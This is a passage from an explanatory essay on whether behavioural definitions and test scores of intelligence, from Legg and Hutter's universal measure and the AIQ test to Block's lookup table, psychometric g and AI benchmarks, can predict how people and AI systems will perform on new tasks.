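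This defence is convincing when one agent can do what another does and more. It is weaker for agents with different strengths, like A and B. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would give more weight to those built from logical rules. Programmers have used both languages for decades, so neither machine is contrived, and the two could easily rank a pair of specialists differently.

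Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what "natural" means. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines imitate one another, and found that his method has no solution. We could instead require that our machine and some standard machine can imitate each other using short programs, but somebody would have to choose the standard machine, and the rule might still allow dogmatic machines. If we want an agent to stick to a policy whenever its expected reward is above 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. For the original machine to imitate the dogmatic one, its program mainly has to describe the original machine and the favoured policy, and a policy of doing nothing has a short description.

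Even if everyone agreed on a machine, an agent's score would depend almost entirely on simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but Alexander (2019) observes in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that these contribute almost nothing to the score. The definition's "wide range of environments" is infinite, but the weights add up to at most 1, so a finite list of environments, mostly puzzles, must carry nearly all of the weight. Whether 100 bits is the right cut-off depends on the machine. A hundred bits is about twelve typed characters. Running a hospital would take far longer to describe, so an agent's talent for it would hardly affect its score.

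### Measuring it: the AIQ test

Legg and Veness built a test that approximates universal intelligence without calculating K. They generate environments by writing programs at random, choosing each bit as if by tossing a coin. Any particular 10-bit program comes up half as often as any particular 9-bit program, so short programs automatically get more weight. An agent's score, which they call the algorithmic intelligence quotient (AIQ), is its average reward over the sample.

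The programs are in BF, a language with only eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added an instruction for producing random symbols. In each round the program reads the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round, because it may never stop. They also run every program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero. Almost 40% of the environments came from programs of ten symbols or fewer. The shortest programs were dull, but by about 30 symbols the researchers could not understand many of them.

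Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 rounds, the random agent scored lowest, followed by Freq, which usually repeats whichever action has the highest average reward so far and ignores what it observes. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, did better than Freq. MC-AIXI scored highest. It is a computable approximation to AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. They had expected this order. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI did less well relative to the others, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn.

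The scores match expectations, which is reassuring, but those expectations came from knowing how the agents work. Legg and Veness accept that no experiment can show that a test of intelligence is correct. They also tried only one reference machine, though minor variations on it, such as a different number of symbols, made no qualitative difference.

Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) reports scores within 1.4 points of the originals for all the simpler agents. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before in runs of 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points lower in runs of 100,000, perhaps because he didn't know its original settings. The agents' best scores were in the same order as before. But when he varied the number of available actions, the order changed, contrary to what Legg and Veness had found. He suggested that he might have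 tuned the agents too closely to the standard five actions. In the published study, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judged the test reliable but sensitive to its settings and dependent on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter had demonstrated this dependence with extreme examples, and it also occurs, in a milder form, with ordinary ones.

Researchers have since tried the test on more modern agents. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared Q-learning with two methods that train neural networks. All three reached similar top scores after enough training, but their scores differed widely after only a little training. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) extended the work to a version of Q-learning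 that uses a neural network. Universal intelligence can therefore be measured, at least roughly and for small agents.

### What the score can predict

An AIQ score can be used to predict an agent's performance on similar tasks because the test environments are a random sample. An agent that averages 50 on 10,000 of them should average about 50 on the next 10,000. This reasoning does not extend to predicting how the agent would do if it were altered.

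Vadinský ran 840 versions of MC-AIXI with different settings for 100,000 rounds each, and their average score was 47.5. Versions that planned only one round ahead averaged 39.8, while those that planned two to five rounds ahead averaged 49.5. If someone builds another version, we can forecast its score better from how far ahead it plans than from the overall average. We know this only from the scores of the many versions Vadinský tested, but the forecast also uses a fact about how the agent works.

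Knowing two agents' exact scores may not be enough to predict how well they will do when combined. Alexander considers a team that acts as one agent if the first number it observes is even, and as the other if it is odd. Suppose there are two equally weighted environments, one that opens with an even number and one with an odd number. Agent C earns 0.4 in the even one and 0.9 in the odd one, and agent D earns 0.9 and 0.4. Both average 0.65, which beats a mediocre agent that earns 0.5 in each. But a team that acts as C on even numbers and as D on odd ones earns 0.4 in both environments and loses to the mediocre agent. We could have predicted this from the agents' results in each environment and the rule for combining them, but not from their averages. Alexander left open whether better members always make a better team under Legg and Hutter's own weights.

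### Allowing for experience and prior knowledge

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has already met. He argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

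Suppose two people pass the same driving test, one after 20 hours of lessons and the other after 60, but the faster learner had already ridden a motorcycle for ten years. She may not be the more able of the two, because her riding experience could explain why she needed fewer lessons. Chollet's definition would account for that experience as well as the hours of lessons.

An agent's universal intelligence score partly reflects how fast it learns, because slow learners miss out on reward, but the score isn't adjusted for what the agent knew at the start. Leike and Hutter show that a lookup table can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. The table lists what AIXI would do after every possible history up to a certain number of steps. After that it can do anything, because discounting makes later rewards negligible. With ten possible inputs at each step and twenty steps, the table would need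 about 10²⁰ entries, which is too many to build in practice, but it would score extremely well without learning anything. Under Chollet's definition, the entries would count as prior knowledge, so the table would rate as having little intelligence.

Efficiency in learning is different from efficiency in computing, which Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

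Chollet's definition is probably more useful than a bare skill score for predicting how a system will do on new tasks. Someone who picked up three languages quickly from a few lessons will probably learn a fourth faster than someone who needed ten years for each. But the definition still scores behaviour. We set the tasks, measure how fast the system improves, and adjust for what its developers built in and trained it on, which they often don't disclose. None of this requires a theory of how the system learns, so we can't predict from the definition alone how well a new learning algorithm will do. Someone also has to choose the range of tasks and decide how much each one matters.

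### Is any single scale free of arbitrary choices?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept a definition by results much like Legg and Hutter's, but deny that it gives each system a place on one scale. To produce a single number, we would have to divide all problems into types, weight each type, score the system on each and combine the scores. They argue that nobody can make these choices in a non-arbitrary way. A system might score 3.56 on one such model, but some other model that is about equally plausible would give a very different score.

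Counting every environment equally doesn't solve the problem either, because people would fail almost all their goals in the deep sea, in interstellar space or at the centre of a star. If we count only the environments where people usually live and the tasks they value, we build a human standard into the scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare blaming a self-driving car for playing chess badly to a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in the sea.

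How two agents rank depends on how the environments are weighted. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. If two policies ever act differently, some environment leads both to the point where they differ, then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. So without weights, AIXI does not outrank an agent that does nothing.

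Alexander tries to avoid numerical weights by letting environments vote on which of two agents is more intelligent. Because there are infinitely many voters, the method needs a rule for which sets of them count as a winning side, and different rules can give different winners. Logicians have proved that there are suitable rules under which no single environment decides everything, but also that nobody can write such a rule down.

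A single number can be useful even though, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly say, no set of weights is correct for every purpose. A consumer price index also depends on weights, such as how much bread counts compared with petrol. Statisticians base these on what households buy, so the index is useful to most households, though less so to someone who spends half her income on medicine. Legg and Veness suggest similarly weighting each challenge by how likely an agent is to meet it, using a reference machine that simulates the real world. They chose BF instead because such a machine would be far harder to build. In Vadinský's account, Goertzel's version of the formula gives explicit weights to both environments and goals, so anyone who disagrees with the weights can see them and substitute others.

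A single number loses less information when different abilities are more closely correlated. If agents that do well in mazes nearly always do well in markets, most reasonable weights will produce similar rankings, but if the two abilities are unrelated, the ranking will mostly reflect the choice of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, following the psychologist Howard Gardner, think that even human abilities are poorly correlated, though the positive correlations behind *g* suggest otherwise. We can only find out how closely AI systems' abilities are correlated by testing many systems on many kinds of task.

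## Why does success on many tasks not reveal what produced it?

Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a test score usually fits more than one explanation of what produced it. Philosophers call this underdetermination. It matters for prediction because two systems with the same score may perform differently as soon as someone changes the tasks or the systems.

### A multiplication table and long multiplication

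Suppose one machine stores the product of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, which takes 10,000 entries, and looks up each answer. Another machine runs a program for long multiplication, and stores only the 100 products of single digits and the rules for combining them. Both machines answer all 10,000 questions correctly, but only the second can multiply 123 by 456, because the first has no entry for it.

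Extending the table to three-digit numbers would require a million entries. The largest two-digit product, 9,801, takes 14 bits to store, and the largest three-digit product, 998,001, takes 20. The table would grow from 140,000 bits to 20 million, but the program would not need to grow.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) builds a definition on this contrast, dividing the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give by the length of the system's full description in bits. The two-digit table scores 13.3 divided by 140,000, or about 0.0001. (Choi gives 0.00005, which doesn't follow even from the paper's assumption of 7 bits an entry.) Choi puts the long-multiplication program at about 800 bits, so it scores 0.017 on two-digit numbers, and its score rises without limit as the numbers get longer. In Choi's terms, a system knows a subject if it can give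 ever more answers without a longer description, and memorises if its description has to grow with the number of answers.

To apply this definition, we have to know what a system contains, and we can't learn that from a score on two-digit questions. A chip that adds 32-bit numbers gives the same answers on those numbers as an addition program. Choi counts only the program as knowing addition, because a chip for longer numbers would need more gates.

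The table and the program also respond differently to damage. If the table loses one entry, it gets one question wrong, but if the program loses its entry for 7 × 8, it fails whenever the first number contains a 7 and the second contains an 8, which happens in 361 of the 10,000 questions. Removing working memory also impairs the program more, because long multiplication has to store intermediate results and looking up an answer does not. As Choi points out, someone who multiplies reliably with a pencil may fail without one, despite following the same rules.

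We can forecast all of this if we know how the machines work, but their perfect scores give us no basis for it. A purely behavioural test on three-digit numbers would also tell the machines apart, but the person most likely to think of it already suspects that one of them is using a table.

The system that scores higher on a test can even be the one that does worse later. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, describes two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and a few shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on the routes she knows, so she would score higher on a test of those routes. Beth will do better when they have to drive somewhere new or avoid rush-hour traffic.

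Neural networks can differ in this way even when nobody designed the difference. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two small transformers with the same architecture to multiply four-digit numbers. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. One network saw only questions and answers, and it got fewer than 1% of the answers right. The other also saw the intermediate steps at first. The researchers removed these steps a few at a time until only the question and answer were left, and this network got 100% of the answers right.

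The middle digits of the answer are the hardest. The thousands digit, for example, depends on four products of single digits, plus a carry that depends on six more. The unsuccessful network learned the first digit and the last three, but never the four in between. Both networks would have scored nearly full marks on a test of only the last two digits.

Bai and colleagues then examined the networks' internal workings. The successful network multiplied pairs of digits early on, stored the results, and retrieved the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. The researchers could also read a running sum from its internal state much more accurately than from the unsuccessful network's. Making the unsuccessful network six times deeper didn't help, but after training to predict the running sum, it learned to multiply perfectly without seeing any worked steps. This is good evidence that the researchers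 had found what was missing. Small changes in how the task is presented can matter just as much. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer got 89% of multiplications right with spaces between the digits and 1% without them.

### A machine that converses from a table

The philosopher Ned Block applied the same idea to conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first stated the behavioural definition of intelligence in its strongest form, as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. People who are paralysed or pretend to be stupid have this capacity even if they never show it.

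Block then imagined a machine with this capacity and no intelligence. A person can type only finitely many things in an hour. A team of programmers writes down a sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then to everything the person might type next, and so on until they have covered the hour. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine only looks up the conversation so far and types the stored reply. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply, including any clever puns.

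He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, one as White and the other as Black. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones is certain to win one game and lose the other, or draw both. That would be a very good result for a beginner, but we can't infer from it how Jones would do against one grandmaster alone.

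Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, but he allows that different kinds of process can produce intelligent behaviour. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but their minds worked differently. He rules out only processes that are too simple, and admits that he can't say much about what other processes have that the simple ones lack.

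McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that we can dismiss even the lookup table as unintelligent. Suppose scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind. A computer could then build the table, without a team of people inventing replies, by working out the program's reply to every possible conversation and storing the results. Programmers often speed up software in the same way, by calculating answers in advance. If the original program was intelligent, McDermott sees no good reason to deny that the table is too.

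Anyone who knows that the replies come from a table can predict when it will run out, whether or not they call it intelligent. The table has no replies left after an hour, while a person or the original program could carry on. McDermott himself describes the table as having the same intelligence with a shorter lifespan.

### What follows if no such table could exist

Block's table would be enormous. He cites an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

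In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a conversation such a table could handle. He assumed that English carries about one bit of information per letter, since most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. At a normal speaking rate that comes to about 17 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. Shieber allowed 10²⁰⁰, but even a table that large would cover less than a minute of conversation.

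Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, repeated the calculation with different assumptions and found that a table filling the universe could store replies for about 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds. Signals need time to cross the table and return with a reply, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. For a table with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is less than six seconds.

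Nobody could test a machine on every possible conversation, but Shieber argues that a random sample is enough. If a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks, the chance that it would do so for more than 750 out of 1,000 randomly chosen sequences is less than one in 10²⁶. A machine that passes such a test almost certainly has a very wide ability, and in our universe it can't have a stored reply for every case. In practice, however, judges ask the sorts of questions people usually ask instead of choosing remarks at random, and a machine could be much better at those questions than at the rest.

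Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also anticipated the suggestion of adding a condition to the definition, that a system must respond sensibly without exponentially growing storage or search. He points out that the definition would then no longer be purely behavioural, because the new condition is about what happens inside the system. Shieber agrees that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence, but he thinks the extra condition is harmless because physics ensures that every real machine meets it.

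This seems right for the table, and it shows that behaviour can sometimes reveal something about a system's insides. But we need physics as well as the test results, and we mostly learn how the system does not work. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a more ambitious version of the argument, that we could explain how a compact, efficient program converses like a person only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting, but he is reluctant to infer that any such program would be conscious.

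Even among compact programs, several kinds could produce the same conversation. Block imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so works out what you would type. Simulating you for a year would take no more storage than simulating you for an hour, because the computer solves the same equations repeatedly. The same computer could simulate a kettle, so it needs no built-in knowledge of language or reasoning. A machine that needs much less computation might combine a modest number of stored conversations with a few tricks. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone mentioned a father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

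Researchers have asked the same question about language models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reviews the evidence on whether these models are more than approximate lookup tables and concludes, with some qualifications, that they are. It draws on both the models' test results and studies of their internal computations.

### Is it a fallacy to infer the method from the success?

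Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that inferring general intelligence from a passed test commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if any system with general intelligence would pass the test, a system that passes may not have general intelligence, because something else could have produced the result. Roitblat gives the example of an exam, where passing doesn't show whether the candidate knew the subject or just had the answer key.

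Roitblat's main example is ARC-AGI, a test that Chollet designed to measure abstraction and reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Roitblat suggests that developers could generate all the patterns that fit the test's constraints and pay people to label the rule behind each one. A model that reported these labels could then score as well as one that worked out the rules itself, even though people had done the abstraction.

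Roitblat is right that success doesn't logically entail a particular method, but hardly anything in science follows from observations by logic alone. It is more useful to ask how likely the success would be under each explanation. Suppose we suspect a student of having the answer key to a published exam. Full marks on that exam wouldn't help us decide whether she knows the subject, because we would expect them either way. Suppose we then give her ten new questions, each with four possible answers. If she only had the key, she would have to guess, and her chance of getting all ten right would be about one in a million. Inferring that she knows the subject has the same logical form in both cases, but the evidence is far stronger if she gets the new questions right. Having the key also couldn't explain how she solved a problem that nobody had solved before.

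Success on new problems can therefore rule out memorised answers, but it can't distinguish between methods that would all solve those problems. Choi describes a man who can only add, and who multiplies 34 by 27 through repeated addition on a scratchpad. His answers are as good as anyone's, on numbers of any length. Timing him might still reveal his method, because repeated addition takes longer for 34 × 9 than for 34 × 2. But to interpret the timings, we would need some idea of which methods he might be using.

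Roitblat accepts that tests are appropriate when the tested task is itself the goal, such as reading X-rays. If a hospital has tested a system on its own X-rays, next month's X-rays will be similar, so it does little harm that the test doesn't reveal how the system succeeds. This matters more if the hospital buys a new scanner, because the new images may differ from those in the test.

### If intelligence is success, what could we discover about it?

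Linch raised another objection, that a behavioural definition guarantees that more intelligent systems do better overall. No observation could count against this claim. (Critics have made a similar charge against the idea of biological fitness.) Calling a system intelligent also can't explain its overall success, since under this definition it only repeats that the system succeeds.

Linch describes an agent that gains trust by proving that it is dim. Suppose two agents spend half their time working alone and half making deals. The cleverer one earns 10 working alone but only 2 from deals, because others fear it will outwit them. The other earns 7 working alone and 8 from deals, because anyone can check that it is too simple to cheat. It averages 7.5, compared with 6 for the cleverer agent. If these are the environments that count, the simpler agent is more intelligent by the behavioural definition,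 and we were wrong to call the other one cleverer.

It seems more natural to say that the less intelligent agent did better, and to ask how often this happens. But we can only ask that if we measure intelligence by something other than overall success, such as how many steps ahead an agent can plan. Ngo was willing to say that adding memory or computing power had made an agent less intelligent if it made the agent do worse across a suitably wide range of environments. That is consistent, but it doesn't tell us when extra memory or computing power will make an agent do worse.

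The definition allows intelligence to be a handicap in a particular environment. Suppose three investors consider the same project. The first thinks only about the likely sales and invests, earning 10. The second also notices a competitor, so she sells early and loses 10. The third sees that the competitor is about to go bankrupt, invests more and earns 20. Someone who usually thinks further ahead may do worse here than someone who doesn't, so whether intelligence helps in this case is an empirical question.

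We can also avoid circularity by measuring success on some tasks and predicting it on others. If we define a fast runner as one with good times in past races, it is trivial that fast runners did well in those races, but not that they will do well next month or over twice the distance. Similarly, we could score systems on 50 tasks and use the scores to predict how they will rank on 50 others, which is a real prediction because it might fail. Whether it succeeds depends on how closely the abilities involved are correlated, a question psychologists have studied in people for over a century.

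### Three explanations of the same test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, meaning that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022, *Guest Editors’ Introduction* to a special issue on network psychometrics). People who are good with words might instead have been worse with shapes, because they had spent their time on words.

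The statistical factor *g* summarises these correlations. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests, and it also predicts success at school and work. Most psychologists interpret *g* as a real attribute that causes people to do well or badly on tests, but it might instead be a consequence of their scores, just as a price index is calculated from prices and doesn't cause them.

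Spearman explained the correlations between test scores by a common cause. Suppose each person's score on a test is the sum of their general ability and a skill specific to that test. If general ability and the specific skills all vary independently and to the same extent, half of the variance in each score comes from general ability, and any two tests will have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

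Godfrey Thomson showed that this result doesn't require a general ability. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes his theory that each test draws on many small mental elements, which he called bonds. Suppose there are 100 bonds that vary independently, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will then share about 25 bonds, half of those each one uses, so their correlation will again be about 0.5, even though no single bond has to play a part in every test.

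Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed that abilities may start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another to grow, which they call mutualism. A child with a larger vocabulary may find it easier to follow an argument, and one who reasons well may find it easier to work out what new words mean. A simplified version has two abilities, *x* and *y*. Each ends up at a level that depends on its own separate limit, *a* or *b*, plus 27% of the level of the other:

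x = a + 0.27y and y = b + 0.27x

Solving these equations shows that *x* is proportional to a + 0.27b and *y* to b + 0.27a, so both abilities depend on both limits. If the limits vary independently and to the same extent, the correlation between *x* and *y* is 2 × 0.27 / (1 + 0.27²), which is again 0.5.

Under all three models, if a woman scores 10 points above average on one test, we should expect her to score about 5 points above average on the other. But if we raise her score on one test by 10 points through training, the effect on her other score depends on which model is correct.

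| Explanation | Correlation between two tests | Gain on the untrained test |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause (Spearman) | 0.5 | 0 if training improves only the specific skill; 10 if it improves general ability |
| Overlapping processes (Thomson) | About 0.5 | About 5, if training improves all the bonds used in the trained test equally |
| Mutual reinforcement (van der Maas and colleagues) | 0.5 | 2.7, once the abilities have had time to affect each other |

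The correlation is enough to predict how the woman will do on new tasks, as long as she doesn't change. To predict how she will change, we need to know what produces the correlation. For example, damage to a general ability should lower every score, while damage to a few of Thomson's bonds should lower some scores more than others.

### What happens when people train one ability?

Correlations can provide some evidence about which model is right. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reports several objections to Thomson's theory from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. If tests correlate because they share bonds, similar tests should correlate strongly. But repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards often correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tests correlate highly. Jensen and Eysenck also thought Thomson's theory predicted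 that brain damage would cause general impairments, but it sometimes causes very specific ones. This objection depends on how the bonds are arranged in the brain, since damage to bonds that only a few tests use would have specific effects.

The same review argues that *g* theory explains differences between people well but doesn't explain how the mind works or develops. After a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on where *g* comes from. All three explanations may be partly true.

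Following people as they grow up gives more direct evidence about mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 were tested twice, on average about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than either a *g* model or a model in which people invest their reasoning ability in acquiring knowledge, as van der Maas and colleagues would predict. But the researchers didn't change anyone's vocabulary, so something else, such as a better school, may have contributed to both a larger vocabulary and faster progress in reasoning.

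Training experiments avoid this problem by changing one ability and measuring the others. Many train working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2015), by Jacky Au and colleagues, combined 20 studies of a task in which people watch a stream of items and say whether each one matches the item a set number of places earlier. The trained groups gained 0.24 standard deviations more than the control groups on tests of reasoning, equivalent to 3.6 IQ points.

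Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reached a more negative conclusion in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of “Far Transfer”* (2016), a larger analysis that combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. People who trained their working memory got better at other working-memory tasks, but they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with people who had spent the time on another activity. This comparison is fairer than one with people who did nothing, because people who have just completed weeks of training may expect to improve and so try harder.

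These results fit Spearman's model if training improves only specific skills. They count against a version of Thomson's model in which practice improves all of a test's bonds equally, but Thomson could reply that practice improves only a few. Mutualism predicts a small benefit. In the simplified model above, training that raised working memory by 0.5 standard deviations would eventually raise reasoning by about 0.14 standard deviations. A single experiment would need roughly 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects, so the lack of a clear benefit is some evidence against mutualism, unless the benefit takes longer to appear than most of these studies last.

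In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. But we can't tell from this estimate which abilities improved. A person's average on ten tests rises by three points whether she gains three points on every test or ten points on three of them and none on the rest. In the first case, we would expect her to do better on an eleventh test too. In the second, it would depend on whether that test used one of the three skills she had improved.

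## What can test scores predict on their own?

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains that his belief that Garry Kasparov is a highly intelligent chess player leads him to expect wins, though he can't foresee Kasparov's moves. He expects Kasparov to beat an ordinary grandmaster, and a draw or a loss would count against his belief. But Yudkowsky plays too badly to distinguish between the two players' moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself.

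He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts that they will reach the airport from anywhere in the city. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the roads.

In a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader of the essay objected that coins are predictable in the same way. We can't predict a single toss, but we can predict that about half of 10,000 tosses will be heads, and nobody thinks coins are intelligent. Another reader compared Kasparov to a pinball machine. If we know the chance of the ball going left or right at each point, we can work out that it will reach the bottom. This reader thought that knowing the chances of Kasparov's individual moves would not be enough to predict that he will win, because we also need to know that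 he is trying to. Strictly, the chances of every move by both players in every position would be enough to calculate how often he would win. But nobody knows those chances, and his results are easy to look up.

Past results alone are enough for a numerical forecast. The Elo system rates chess players purely on their wins, draws and losses, and forecasts the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above her opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. The same formula works for people and for chess programs, even though they choose their moves quite differently.

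These predictions about similar tasks show that "cannot predict" is too strong as a general charge, but they have limits. We can't tell from a friend's record of driving in one city how well he would find his way in another, or whether he wants us to catch our flight.

### From an ability test to a job

Employers often give applicants a test of general mental ability, with questions about words, numbers and shapes, to predict how well they would do tasks that aren't on the test, such as selling insurance or repairing radios. In a 1998 summary of research, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that the correlation between scores on such tests and job performance was 0.51. Other papers have cited the summary more than 6,500 times.

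Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reduced the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), mainly because they disagreed with how earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction. We can only observe the job performance of people who were hired. If an employer hires only high scorers, their scores will be close together, and the correlation between scores and performance will be weaker than it would have been among all the applicants. For the same reason, height is a poor guide to who plays best on a professional basketball team, where nearly everyone is tall.

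If an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants, their scores will vary only about 60% as much as all applicants' scores, and correcting for this raises the correlation by about two-thirds. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way, such as by interview. These employees' scores usually vary at least 90% as much as applicants' scores, so the correction should be small. Earlier researchers applied the large correction to all the studies. That correction would turn an observed correlation of 0.20 into about 0.33, when the right answer might be 0.22 at most.

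*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) finds a still lower correlation of 0.22 in studies from this century. The table shows what each estimate implies for someone with an IQ of 115 (one standard deviation above average), if test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve.

| Estimate | Correlation | Share of variance in job performance | Chance of outperforming the average worker |
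|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 26% | 72% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 10% | 63% |
| *A Contemporary Look*, 2023 | 0.22 | 5% | 59% |

Without a test, the chance would be 50%. Even the lowest estimate is useful to a company that hires thousands of people, but it is a poor guide to any one of them.

Some psychologists reject the revision. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends correcting for range restriction in studies of existing employees and denies that ability tests predict much less than people thought. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* argues that how well ability predicts performance depends on how researchers measure performance. In a large US Army project, ability correlated 0.65 with soldiers' general proficiency but only 0.15 with ratings by their supervisors and peers. The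 project included exercises such as repairing a broken radio while an observer checked each step. Most people try hard when someone is watching, whereas a supervisor's rating also reflects how hard they work the rest of the time.

Tests that resemble the job generally predict performance better than ability tests do. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives average correlations of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which applicants all answer the same job-related questions, and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge. But correlations vary widely, and for ability tests they are below 0.13 in about a tenth of settings and above 0.49 in another tenth. Employers also can't test job knowledge if applicants have yet to learn the job. Ability remains the best predictor known of how people will do in long and expensive training.

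We can therefore predict how people will do on new tasks from their scores alone, though not very precisely. We know how accurate these predictions are because researchers have compared the scores and job performance of many thousands of other people. The predictions may become less accurate as jobs change. Sackett and colleagues report one suggestion that the correlation has fallen because many older studies covered manufacturing jobs, while employers now care more about teamwork.

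### Do AI benchmarks measure one ability?

AI researchers compare models using benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, a few scores may be enough to predict the rest. Researchers have looked for this pattern with factor analysis, the method behind *g*. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early attempt that found a single dominant factor, strongly correlated with model size.

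A factor that correlates with model size can separate small models from large ones, but it may not help us choose between two large ones. Similarly, if we tested children aged 5 to 15 together, those who were better at arithmetic would also run faster, because both improve with age. But among ten-year-olds, arithmetic scores might not predict running speed.

Predictions can also have large errors even when one factor dominates. Suppose models' scores on ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7. A single dimension then accounts for 73% of the variance, which is more than *g* usually does in people. If we use each model's average on the ten to predict its score on an eleventh benchmark of the same kind, our errors will still be about 57% as large as if we had predicted the same score for every model.

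The factors also depend on which models the researchers include. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that two factor analyses of language models, published only months apart, found different factors. Psychologists can reuse what they learned from earlier samples because people change little from one decade to the next, but AI companies release new kinds of model every few months.

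### Why an average of 79.8% is little help with the next question

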